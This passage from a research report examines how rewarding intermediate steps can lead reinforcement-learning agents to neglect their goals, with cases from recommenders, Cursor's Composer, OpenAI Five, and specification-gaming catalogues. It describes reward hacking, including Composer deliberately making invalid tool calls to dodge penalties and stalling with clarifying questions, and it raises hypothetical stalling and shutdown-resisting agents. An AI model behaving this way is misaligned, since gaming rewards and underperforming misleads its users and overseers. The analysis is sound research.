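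Spotify has also looked beyond a user's first response when recommending podcasts. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), its older system favoured podcasts that a user was likely to try for the first time. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) also estimated how many days people would go on listening. Suppose that recommending podcast A raises the chance of a first listen by 10 percentage points, and that its listeners return on one later day on average. Recommending podcast B raises the chance by only 4 points, but its listeners return on ten later days on average. Counting the first day, B adds more expected days of listening (0.04 × 11 = 0.44) than A (0.10 × 2 = 0.20), even though A produces more first listens.

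In A/B tests, the new system substantially improved measures such as overall podcast listening, which suggests that a first listen is a poor proxy for a lasting habit. The result does not show a reinforcement learning agent pursuing the wrong goal, because the older system was a model that predicted first listens. The new system used a single step of a reinforcement learning method. It avoided conflation because it used future value to choose between podcasts, not as a reward.

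Other efforts to recommend more satisfying items do not provide the same kind of evidence about reinforcement learning. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu et al., 2024) aimed at long-term satisfaction but left further reinforcement learning methods to future work. Arab News reported that YouTube had begun using a large user survey to predict which videos people would find most gratifying, but did not link the change to reinforcement learning.

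### Facebook's notifications

Facebook used to choose push notifications by predicting clicks and meaningful interactions. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that replaced this system for some types of notification and decides whether to send or drop each one. The agent earns reward when the person interacts or is active on Facebook, and is penalized for each notification it sends.

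Activity is at best a means to a worthwhile visit, so such an agent could learn to pester people. If a notification adds 0.15 in expected reward for activity and the penalty is 0.1, sending it increases the total expected reward, however annoying it is. As a second safeguard, the agent sent a notification only if the expected benefit exceeded a threshold, which a controller adjusted to keep the proportion of notifications sent close to the old system's. The agent could therefore change which notifications people received more easily than how many they received.

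Gauci and colleagues report a "significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions" but do not say how large it was or whether people welcomed the notifications. They also report that the older predictive models for notifying people who manage Facebook pages had increased the managers' activity but somewhat lowered quality, including the click rate. The developers say the reinforcement learning agent improved daily, weekly and monthly measures without that loss, but again they give no figures.

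### A coding assistant trained on its users

In an open-source demonstration, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a coding assistant's model earns reward when the user accepts its suggestion within 10 seconds. Accepting a suggestion is a step towards working code, but the user may delete it a minute later. The demonstration is an example of rewarding an intermediate step, but it provides no evidence of a failure.

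Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on how people responded to it in real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which the company collects these responses, turns them into rewards, retrains the model and tests it. Cursor could release a new version every five hours. AI Beat discussed the post in *the agent learns to dodge* (March 2026).

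In A/B tests, this training increased the measure of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28 percent and reduced follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction by 3.13 percent. It also led to two faults.

The first case involved tool calls, such as requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, trying a task with a 20 percent chance of success earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. The model does better to try only when its chance of success is above 50 percent. Cursor fixed the fault by counting invalid calls as negative examples. The fault was not conflation, because an invalid call is not a step towards finishing the task and earned no reward of its own.

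The second fault is closer to the subject of this report. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Jackson and colleagues write that, if this is left unchecked, "editing rates decrease precipitously". They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward, which stabilised the behaviour.

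A clarifying question is a real step towards a good edit, so this case meets requirement (a). It meets (b) only loosely, because the model seems to have avoided a penalty by asking rather than earned a reward, much like the Atari agent that became passive when annotators punished deaths. On (c), the post shows the editing rate but not how much worse the model served its users. The fix supports (d), although the post does not give the old or new reward.

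Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark. That is plausible for faults that annoy people immediately. But by their own account, they discovered the fall in editing through monitoring, and a company can monitor only what it thinks to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, since users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

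### The AI therapist and the agent that stays on

The AI therapist that Marklund and colleagues describe is hypothetical. It could keep earning reward for one-minute abstentions from a compulsion without ever building up to a cure.

Whether stalling earns more reward than curing depends on what happens after a cure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each successful session earns a reward of 1 and that a cure takes 15 sessions and earns another 20. Curing the patient earns 35 in total, and a therapist who stalls passes that in the 36th session. But if a new patient replaces each cured one, curing earns about 2.3 per session and stalling only 1. A provider could remove the incentive to stall in this example by training the AI on results across many patients. The AI would also have to be trained on rewards summed over sessions, unlike the chatbots that developers trained one reply at a time.

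The agent that stays on so that it can keep collecting reward for steps towards shutdown is also hypothetical. The more familiar worry is that an AI system would resist shutdown because staying on helps it achieve almost any other goal.

### Why the public record is thin

Companies seldom publish enough of a reward function for outsiders to test it. Even Wang and colleagues, who give the formulas for their two new rewards, withhold several thresholds for "business-compliance reasons". Gauci and colleagues list what their notification agent earns reward for, but not the size of each reward.

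Developers also fix faults before anyone outside hears of them. Cursor, for example, tests each new version of Composer before release and may never disclose the faults it catches. Such faults are therefore probably more common in development than the published cases show, and those cases are little help in estimating how many remain in released products.

There may also be fewer suitable recommender systems than it appears. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* that some deployed systems, such as OneRec, use reinforcement learning to match a ranking model's scores and do not optimise long-term reward. They also list uncertainty about the reward as one obstacle to wider use. Their own reward for recommending music gives one like the same weight as ten complete listens, and they tested it only on recorded data and simulated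 responses.

The end is often the hardest thing to measure. Surveys reach few users, and a change in someone's habits can take months. If a recommender increased viewing but made users less satisfied, a company that tracks only watch time would record a success. Measurement is easier when the end is money. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a trial in five hotels where the agent's reward was payments for reservations, net of cancellations. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8 percent compared with similar hotels, and the chain could read that result from its own accounts.

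## Intermediate rewards that did not lead agents astray

Many agents have earned rewards for intermediate steps and gone on to reach the goal, as the robot arm with the full staged reward did. Failures alone cannot show how often these rewards fail. The successes also help identify what keeps an agent from stopping once it has collected the reward for a step.

### Passing cars in Enduro

In Enduro, an Atari driving game, the player scores by passing other cars, which an agent that steers at random seldom does. Christiano and colleagues found that a standard algorithm, A3C, struggled to learn the game from its score. Their method also struggled when a program compared clips of play by score. When people made about 5,500 comparisons instead, the agent did better than A3C had with the true score. The researchers explain that people tended to reward any progress towards passing a car.

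The agent might instead have learned to pull up to a car and stay there. It probably could have, since the researchers used feedback in a separate experiment to teach an agent to keep level with other cars. They do not discuss why the first agent kept passing. Perhaps people preferred clips of a completed pass to clips of an approach, so passing earned more reward and each new car gave the agent another chance to earn it. People also kept labelling clips during training, so they would have seen if the agent wasn't passing.

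The result comes from a single run with human labels, and A3C was a weak comparison in this game. Another algorithm, DQN, had done about as well learning from the score alone.

### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 a team of agents called OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, in two straight games. It then won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against the public.

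A reward for winning alone would have come only once per game, after thousands of decisions. OpenAI therefore rewarded many other events as well, which *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists. Some of them are:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying one of the enemy's barracks | 6 |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 |
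| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |

The designers chose the weights early in the project from their knowledge of the game and changed them little afterwards. A kill already brings a lot of gold and experience, both of which earn reward, so the designers gave the kill itself a reward of −0.6 to keep the total in proportion.

The reward for winning is not very large, and a team could in principle earn more by gathering gold than by finishing the game. Several features discourage this. Each building can be destroyed only once, so it earns only one reward. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing heroes' average reward from each hero's own, so two teams that gather gold at the same rate gain nothing from it. Every reward except the one for winning or losing also shrinks by 40 percent for each ten minutes of play. After 40 minutes, the reward for 1,000 gold has fallen from 6 to about 0.8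 (6 × 0.6⁴).

OpenAI introduced the last rule because heroes grow much stronger during a game, so rewards from its later stages would otherwise have dominated training. The rule also gives agents less to gain from prolonging a game. Training against copies of themselves probably discouraged the agents from delaying too, because delay gives a capable opponent time to win.

The matches are good evidence that the intermediate rewards did no serious harm, because those rewards do not count toward winning. The matches do not show which safeguards mattered.

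### Fading the reward out

OpenAI's rule reduces the intermediate rewards as each game goes on. A designer can also reduce them over the course of training, until only the reward for the goal is left.

In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, suppose a bonus of 3 raises the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 2. This is above the threshold of 1.25, so the agent gets trapped there. Going round becomes the best policy again once the designer cuts the bonus below 2.25, three-quarters of its original size.

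Fading out a bonus changes which policy is best, but training may not find that policy. An agent that has settled into staying where it collects the bonus may never try anything else, and an agent that has not yet reached the goal has no reward to learn from once the bonus is gone. One answer is to tie the fading to the agent's success. *Proof-of-Use* gradually replaced its reward for well-supported citations as the agent became more accurate.

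### Paying for a step only once

In *ERA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. It carried out household tasks in one simulator and controlled a robot arm in another.

For the household tasks, the agent earned 4 for completing the task and 1 the first time it met each of the task's conditions. If the task was to wash an apple and put it in the refrigerator, washing the apple earned 1, and washing it again earned nothing. The agent also lost 0.5 whenever it tried something impossible, such as picking up an object with its hand already full. The agent could not keep earning reward by waiting, so it had no reason to delay finishing.

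The table gives success rates on types of task the agent had not encountered during reinforcement learning. *Behaviour* refers to the penalty for impossible actions in the household tasks and a reward for describing the scene in the arm tasks.

| Rewards | Household tasks | Arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 46 | 41.7 |
| Success and subgoals | 49 | 42.8 |
| Success and behaviour | 47 | 41.7 |
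| All three | 60 | 43.8 |

The household test had only 100 tasks, so subgoals by themselves account for three more successes. The large gain came only with both additions.

The arm's rewards were riskier. The arm earned 3 for success, 1 the first time it came close to each object it needed, and 0.5 on every turn in which it described more than three-quarters of the objects correctly. Chen and colleagues advise making the reward for success larger than the most the other rewards can add up to, but the arm's rewards don't follow this advice. Leaving aside the rewards for approaching objects, an arm that describes the scene for all 15 turns and never finishes earns 7.5, while one that finishes on the fifth turn earns 2.5 + 3 = 5.5. The discount factor of 0.99 makes this difference smaller but does not eliminate it.

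An accurate description is a means to moving the arm well, so this reward could lead an agent to treat description as the goal. However, the success rate did not fall. The agent may not have trained long enough to find the policy that earns more reward, since training lasted only 50 rounds and began from a model that could already do many of the tasks.

The designers anticipated that an agent might avoid the penalty for a bad description by giving none, much as Composer avoided a penalty by making invalid tool calls. They therefore scored a missing description as completely wrong.

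### Counting the points in a solution

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) apply once-only rewards to reasoning. They list the intermediate results, called *points*, in a reference solution to each problem. As the model reasons, a judge checks which points it has reached. The reward for each stretch of reasoning is the number of new points reached, so restating an old result adds nothing.

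Rewarding an attempt for each point it reaches could still favour a failed attempt over a successful one. Suppose the reference solution has ten points, the last of which is the answer. An attempt that reaches the first nine and then fails would earn 9, while an attempt that reaches the answer through only three of the earlier points would earn 4. Fu and colleagues solve this by counting every point as reached once the model reaches the answer, so the shorter route earns 10.

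They then prove that the best policies are the same as under a reward for right answers alone. The rewards in an attempt add up to the number of points reached by the end, and only an attempt that reaches the answer can earn the maximum. So if some policy always reaches the answer, a policy can be best under either reward only if it also always reaches the answer.

The proof needs that condition. Suppose the model can choose between two plans. One finds the answer 30 percent of the time and otherwise reaches no points, so it earns an average of 3 from the reward for points. The other always reaches nine points but never the answer, and earns 9. The reward for points therefore favours the second plan, even though a reward for right answers would favour the first.

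The researchers tested the method on synthetic word problems and measured each problem's difficulty by the number of steps on the shortest path to the answer. The table gives success rates in percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| What earns the reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Logically consistent reasoning | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
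| New points from the reference solution | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

Rewarding points helped most where right answers were rare. Rewarding consistent reasoning is a useful comparison because it also rewards intermediate steps, but a consistent step need not bring the model closer to the answer. The advantage of rewarding points was much smaller on real competition mathematics. The model trained this way solved 45.9 percent of held-out problems on the first attempt, compared with 44.1 percent after training on right answers, and it did slightly worse on one of two outside competitions.

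### Charging for lost ground

Rewarding each intermediate step only once suits reasoning because a lemma stays proved. But an agent that works with files or apps can undo a step, and it would still keep the reward.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards changes in progress instead. The researchers trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which a program runs a list of checks to decide whether the agent has completed a task. One task, which has three checks, is to move a wake-up alarm to 6:00 and turn off two others. The researchers ran the checks after every turn and rewarded the agent with half the change in the share that passed. The agent gains 0.17 for turning off one of the two alarms and loses 0.17 for turning it back on, so switching it back and forth earns nothing overall.

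A completed task earns another 1. If Φ is the share of checks that pass at the end, and none passes at the start, the total is

1.5 for a success, and Φ/2 for a failure

A successful attempt therefore always scores at least 1 more than a failed one. This is potential-based shaping, except that the agent keeps its reward for progress when the attempt ends. Ma and colleagues let the agent keep it so that they could rank failed attempts by how far the agent got. As with the reward for points, the best policies stay the same only if some policy always completes the task.

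The larger reward for the end makes that condition less of a worry. If the two plans from before face ten checks instead of ten points, the plan that succeeds 30 percent of the time earns 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, and the plan that always passes nine checks and then fails also earns 0.9/2 = 0.45. The agent would now prefer the first plan if its chance of success were above 30 percent.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, ProCredit completed 71.5 percent of the standard test tasks, 4.1 points more than the best method that rewarded only the final result. The lead shrank to 1.2 points at 9 billion parameters and 0.2 at 35 billion. These are averages over three training runs. Adding the final Φ to the score of the whole attempt did not reliably help by itself. The gain came from also crediting progress to the turn where it occurred.

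### Can an agent earn twice by picking up the same object?

*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents BEACON, a method that divides each attempt at the points where the agent reaches a milestone, such as picking up an object or heating it. The action that reaches the milestone receives the full milestone reward, and each earlier action in that segment receives 5 percent less than the one after it. BEACON does not limit the reward to the first time the agent reaches a milestone or penalize the agent for losing progress.

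The published equations do not prevent a second pick-up from counting as a new milestone. But the training algorithm compares the reward for each action with the average reward per step in the same segment of other attempts that reached at least as many milestones, so the agent does not simply collect the sum of its milestone rewards.

Even so, putting an object down and picking it up again can score well, because the comparison favours milestones reached quickly. Suppose that after picking up a mug, one attempt takes five steps to heat it, and another takes two steps to put it down and pick it up again. With a milestone reward of 1, the five steps earn 0.90 on average and the two steps 0.975, so the average for the two attempts is about 0.94. Both steps of the detour score above that average, while the first of the five useful steps scores 0.13 below it.

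A second comparison works against the detour by crediting every action according to whether the whole attempt succeeded. When Wang and colleagues removed it, success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, fell from 91.4 to 23.4 percent. Agents trained on the final result alone succeeded 72.8 percent of the time. The researchers explain that milestone rewards alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. They do not say whether agents repeated any milestones.

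The same change lowered the success rate less in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it fell from 75.6 to 67.9 percent. The milestones there were pages on the way to the right product, and reaching them was more closely associated with success.

### Approaching a milestone without paying for retreat

*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that looks even more dangerous. It builds on GraphGPO, which merges eight attempts at a task into a map of the states the agent visited and credits each action according to how close the resulting state is to a successful end. MileGPO adds credit for approaching milestones, which it infers from the successful attempts, but like the bicycle's reward, it deducts nothing for moving away. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this one-sided rule does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

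The agent probably does not circle because the algorithm compares each action only with other actions from the same state and never adds these credits up over an attempt. Suppose the agent stands at a milestone three steps from the end. A step forward earns 10 × 0.2² = 0.4 from its position on the map, and a step back earns 10 × 0.2⁴ = 0.016. The credit for approaching the milestone again belongs to a later action, so it cannot make up the difference. The bicycle's algorithm did take later rewards into account, so a loop could increase the total reward.

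The method had a different problem. Choosing the milestones was difficult because even a successful attempt contains steps that contribute nothing. In one attempt that ended with the right purchase, 22 of the 28 actions left the shop's page unchanged. The table shows what happened when the researchers treated all the inferred milestones as equally important.

| Method | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | WebShop |
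|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no milestones | 91.5 | 74.8 |
| All milestones weighted equally | 89.7 | 73.8 |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6 | 78.6 |

The full method gives more weight to states that successful attempts visit more often than failed ones, and it checks whether reaching them brings the agent closer to the end. Weighting all milestones equally did slightly worse than using none, which supports the researchers' view that milestone discovery alone can add noisy credit. But the differences are small, and the researchers trained each version only once. If the effect is real, the measure of progress was at fault, because some of the states it rewarded were not steps toward the end.

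### Did anyone look for the failure?

Most of these papers aimed to raise the success rate. A higher success rate does not prove that no agent stopped short of the goal, but it limits how often that can have happened. BEACON succeeded in 91.4 percent of its test attempts, so at most 8.6 percent can have collected milestones and failed. The limit is much looser for ERA, which failed in 40 percent of the unseen household tasks and 56 percent of the arm tasks. Chen and colleagues sort the errors into perception, reasoning and planning, but they do not report how many failed attempts had earned subgoal rewards or how long the arm took. Those figures would be especially useful for the arm, which could earn more by never finishing.

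Wang and colleagues come closer to a direct check. Late in training, 13 percent of BEACON's attempts reached at least one milestone and then failed, compared with 39 percent when only the final result earned a reward. If the agent had learned to collect milestones instead of finishing, that share should have risen. However, the evidence comes from one training run, and the researchers gathered it to show that BEACON wastes less training data.

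An agent that stalls should take more turns, but the agent trained with ProCredit took about as many as one trained on the final result alone. The researchers found the opposite failure when they discounted later rewards by 5 percent per turn. Extra turns then lowered the credit for earlier ones, so the agent learned to hurry. With the 9-billion-parameter model, the average length of attempts at the hardest tasks fell from 31 turns to 24, and success fell from 19.4 to 9.8 percent. Discounting rewards to stop an agent from lingering can therefore make it skip necessary steps.

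Fu and colleagues also trained a model on very hard mathematics problems with a limit of either 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, then tested it with 16,000. The version trained at 8,000 did worse because it had learned to guess an answer and stop reasoning early. At 4,000 tokens the model never solved a problem in training, so all its reward came from intermediate points. At 8,000 it could sometimes reach the answer, and a correct guess earned credit for every point it had skipped. The researchers suspect that pressure to finish within the limit caused the guessing, and they expect that rewarding only answers could have the same effect.

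## How common the problem is

"How common the problem is" could refer to how often designers reward steps towards a goal, how often agents trained on such rewards neglect the goal, or what share of reward hacking has this cause. A high figure for one would not imply a high figure for the others. For example, nearly every designer might reward steps even if hardly any agents neglected the goal as a result.

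### Rewards in published driving research

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) is an unusually careful review of 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. Knox, Allievi and colleagues included every such paper they had found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue when they began, and added some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They picked ten of the papers arbitrarily and tried to reconstruct the whole reward function for each, usually by writing to its designers.

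"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" counts a reward as shaped if it guides the car's behaviour instead of only measuring outcomes. By this criterion, 13 of the 19 papers it reviewed clearly used shaping, two arguably did, and four did not. One of the arguable rewards encouraged the car to keep to the right when that lane was free. Some US states require this by law, so whether the reward counts as shaping depends on where the car is.

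Most of the shaping in the list does not reward the car for a step. The list includes at least one example from each of the 13 papers. For 11 of them, the examples are penalties, such as for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or steering away from straight ahead. The other two have a positive reward, one for passing other vehicles and one for keeping further away from them. A penalty can make a car drive badly. If changing lanes is penalised, for instance, the car has less reason to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. But a penalty of this kind gives the car no reason to put off arriving, because it gains no reward by lingering to incur the penalty.

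The figure of 13 in 19 is therefore too broad a measure of how often agents are rewarded for means. It may also miss some cases, because Knox and colleagues seem to treat progress along the route as an outcome. The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre travelled. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a 1 km route the car would receive 1,003 points for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked.

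CARLA's reward function ranks a crash above not setting out, as do seven of the nine reward functions that could be compared this way. This is a serious flaw, but mostly a different one from rewarding the means and missing the end. In CARLA, the reward for distance outweighs the penalty for the collision. Arriving still earns the most, so the car has no incentive to stop short of its destination.

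Rewarding progress can mislead in another way. Suppose the car's reward is the fraction of the route it covers. One car always stops halfway, and another completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Both average 0.5, though the researchers would much rather use a service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them halfway to work. As in potential-based shaping, the reward is the change in a score, but here the car keeps its accumulated reward when the trip ends.

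Of the ten papers studied closely, eight used shaping. None separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it could change the best policy. Only one described an undesirable result, in a racing game where the car always steered toward the centre of the track and so did not take the best line.

Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suggest trial and error as a likely reason. Designers described to them how they had created eight of the rewards, and all eight came from this process. A designer who sees a car driving in circles changes the reward and tries again. Published rewards are the final versions, so they are weak evidence of how often the first versions failed. The papers also come from one field and date from before 2021.

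### Thirty people and a thirsty agent

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) later surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92 percent had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward and train an agent. Most were graduate students, from four US research universities.

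The agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal was to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It was hungry whenever it had not just eaten. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, so drinking was purely a means to eating. At every step, it had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty.

Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have matched the goal exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 29 of the 30 participants shaped the reward.

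Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Booth and colleagues computed the best policy directly, so a poorly trained agent cannot explain these failures. Two of the faulty rewards looked like this:

| State of the agent | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 0.5 |
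| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Under reward A, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. This is a nearly pure case of conflation, although the reward of 0.3 is not the only incentive to stay. An agent that becomes thirsty far from the water also loses 1 for every step of the walk back.

Reward B works when the food and water are in neighbouring corners and fails when they are in opposite ones. On the grid this participant used, the distance between them ranges from 3 to 9 steps. An agent that leaves the water has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) of covering 3 steps without becoming thirsty, but only a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of covering 9. The longer trip fails so often that the agent does better by staying put and collecting 0.5 per step. The probability ε has the same effect in the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, where a smaller reward is enough to trap the agent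 if the goal is harder to reach. The participant who submitted reward B had seen the danger and remarked that a positive reward for this state "is not the way to go".

Of the sixteen faulty rewards, eleven worked in the easier layouts. A designer who happened to test only those would have noticed nothing.

Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to how people chose rewards. About 83 percent of participants ranked the four states by how good each was to be in, and only 30 percent commented on how rewards would add up over time. Being hungry but no longer thirsty is a promising state, and a person who scores it on that basis is specifying something like its value rather than a reward.

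The study found a failure rate of 53 percent for people's first reward designs, made with an hour's work on an unfamiliar task. The researchers describe examples of conflation, like A and B, but do not say how many of the sixteen failed in that way. Rewarding an agent for drinking is also not always a mistake. Singh, Lewis and Barto found in 2009 that the best reward for a version of this task gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry. The difference is a small encouragement to drink compared with the reward of at least 0.5 for each step without hunger.

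### How often training on a faulty reward fails

A flawed reward does harm only if the agent learns to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this with nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which the player flies a plane along a river. They trained agents with neural networks of very different sizes on each faulty reward and measured the true reward separately. The third column of the table applies requirement (a), that the rewarded thing be a real step towards the end.

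| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Pays for a means? | Did true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | No | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Arguably | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near a merge | Arguably | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
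| Epidemic | Political cost left out | No | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Surviving without shooting replaces the score | Yes | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces the cost of treatment | No | Yes |

Five of the nine proxy rewards lowered true reward, four of them abruptly once the network passed a certain size. The researchers built all nine to be wrong, so this proportion doesn't measure how often ordinary rewards fail. The count also depends on how the researchers tested the proxies. One Riverraid proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. The table counts it as harmless, but in another test the same kind of proxy lowered true reward after longer training.

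In the traffic case, rewarding the agent for a higher average speed can make the average trip longer. The agent controls a car that is trying to join a highway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are already on the highway. If the agent's car merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second, and each takes 100 seconds to cover a 2,700 m stretch. If it stops on the ramp instead, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second, which raises the average speed of all 21 cars to 28.6. Those 20 trips then take 90 seconds each, but if the stopped car takes ten minutes, the average trip rises to about 114 seconds.

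In the experiment, agents with small networks merged and agents with larger ones stopped. Pan and colleagues later sorted a set of policies trained on this proxy into acceptable and problematic, leaving out ambiguous ones. Seven of the 23 were problematic. It is debatable whether this reward is a case of conflation. Driving faster is a means of arriving sooner, but the researchers treat average speed as another measure of congestion, which would make it a faulty measure.

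Riverraid is a clearer case of rewarding a means, and Pan and colleagues found that it mostly did no harm. The proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. A plane that survives keeps passing checkpoints, which earn points, so larger networks, which flew better and survived longer, also scored more.

Some agents, however, found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where they could survive without making progress. The survival reward had been safe only because surviving normally meant moving forward. Conflation requires that an agent be able to linger, and the bug made that possible.

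*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Karwowski and colleagues, examines the question in randomly generated environments, where researchers can compare many pairs of true and proxy rewards. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In this setting, it means that as an agent optimises an imperfect proxy harder, its true reward first rises and then falls. Karwowski and colleagues found that this often happens, across a wide range of environments and rewards. But a computer generated the proxies, and none of them rewards a state for leading somewhere good, so the result concerns imperfect rewards in general.

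The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the reward. One of the rewards that Booth and colleagues collected gave 0.2 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being thirsty but not hungry and 1 for being neither. Over 5,000 training episodes with this reward, agents using the DDQN algorithm spent an average of 232,055 steps without hunger, while agents using A2C averaged 107. Another 30 runs of each confirmed that the two algorithms differed. The A2C agents may have settled at the water or may never have learned to eat, but the scores don't show which. A failure rate for this reward would therefore mean little unless the algorithm was also named.

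### Counting the catalogue

Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind maintains *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the best-known list of agents that satisfied their objective as written but not as intended. It had around 60 entries by 2020. That year, Krakovna and colleagues named badly designed reward shaping as one cause of the problem, alongside faulty descriptions of the desired outcome, errors in learned rewards and bugs in simulators.

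A later version has 69 entries. Many concern evolutionary algorithms, which breed solutions instead of training an agent on rewards. The list labels 24 entries as reinforcement learning and another 5 as reward modelling. Those 29 can be checked against requirements (a) to (c): the rewarded event brought the agent closer to the intended end at least the first time, the reward came whether or not the end followed, and the agent repeated or prolonged the step instead of continuing toward the end. Requirement (d) is left out because the entries rarely mention a comparison.

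Three entries meet the rule: the bicycle, the soccer robots and the Atari agent that stopped short of the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Seven more are borderline.

| Entry | What the agent did | Why it is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Circled, hitting the same targets | Targets lie on the route, but hitting them does not finish the race |
| *Private Eye* | Looked left and right without catching the suspect | The learned reward may have paid for near misses as well as for getting close |
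| *Elevator Action* | Killed the first enemy over and over on the first floor | Killing an enemy may clear the way, but it is also how the game keeps score |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, treasure room | Used a bug to stay and collect points instead of moving to the next level | The room is on the way to the next level, but the points are not |
| *Road Runner* | Killed itself at the end of level 1 | It was avoiding a loss in level 2, perhaps more than collecting a reward |
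| Line-following robot | Reversed along a straight stretch instead of taking the curve | Staying on the path is a condition of following it more than a stage |
| Pancake robot | Threw the pancake as high as it could | Tossing is part of flipping, but time off the ground is a crude measure of it |

The other 19 do not meet the rule. They include the flipped block, several agents that exploited faults in a simulator, and a second agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which found a way to make a key reappear. That agent repeated a useful step, but its intended goal, according to the entry, was a high score within the rules, so it was not neglecting some further end.

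The count is therefore between 3 and 10 of 29, or 10 to 34 percent. Another reader might classify one or two entries differently. Some entries under other labels also involved reinforcement learning, such as a summarising model rewarded for sharing words with reference summaries. That reward is a faulty measure, so adding this entry to the 29 would lower the share slightly.

### Why the catalogue gives no rate

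We can't calculate a failure rate from the list because it contains only failures, and a rate also requires the number of attempts. Nobody submits an agent that collected its shaping reward and then finished the task. Whether ten cases would be alarming or negligible depends on whether they came from 100 projects or 100,000.

The share of entries with a given cause is not a reliable estimate either, because it depends on what people notice and choose to submit. Krakovna asks for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A burning boat that drives in circles clearly qualifies. An agent that stops halfway to its goal because it earns a high reward there may look undertrained, and its designers may never suspect the reward. Memorable loops could make conflation over-represented in the list, but it could also be under-represented because stalled agents attract less interest.

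The unit of counting is also arbitrary. All five entries on learned rewards come from two papers. Pan and colleagues point out that the paper behind the *Elevator Action* entry reported agents looping for small repeated rewards in two more Atari games, *Kangaroo* and *Bank Heist*, but neither has an entry. Adding both as borderline cases would raise the upper figure from 34 to 39 percent.

Brief descriptions also introduce errors. In the entry for the bicycle, for instance, it circles the goal, when it actually circled its starting point. The newest entries in this version date from 2023, before developers began training language-model agents on the rewards for searches and tool calls described earlier.

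### Current measures of cheating

Researchers now test language models systematically, so they can calculate how often exploits occur. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that use tools on multi-step tasks, such as processing data, reconstructing a set of files or making a program run faster. Some tasks stand alone and others form a chain. The benchmark compares closely related models to test whether reinforcement learning is associated with more exploits, and it also tests whether a more secure environment reduces them.

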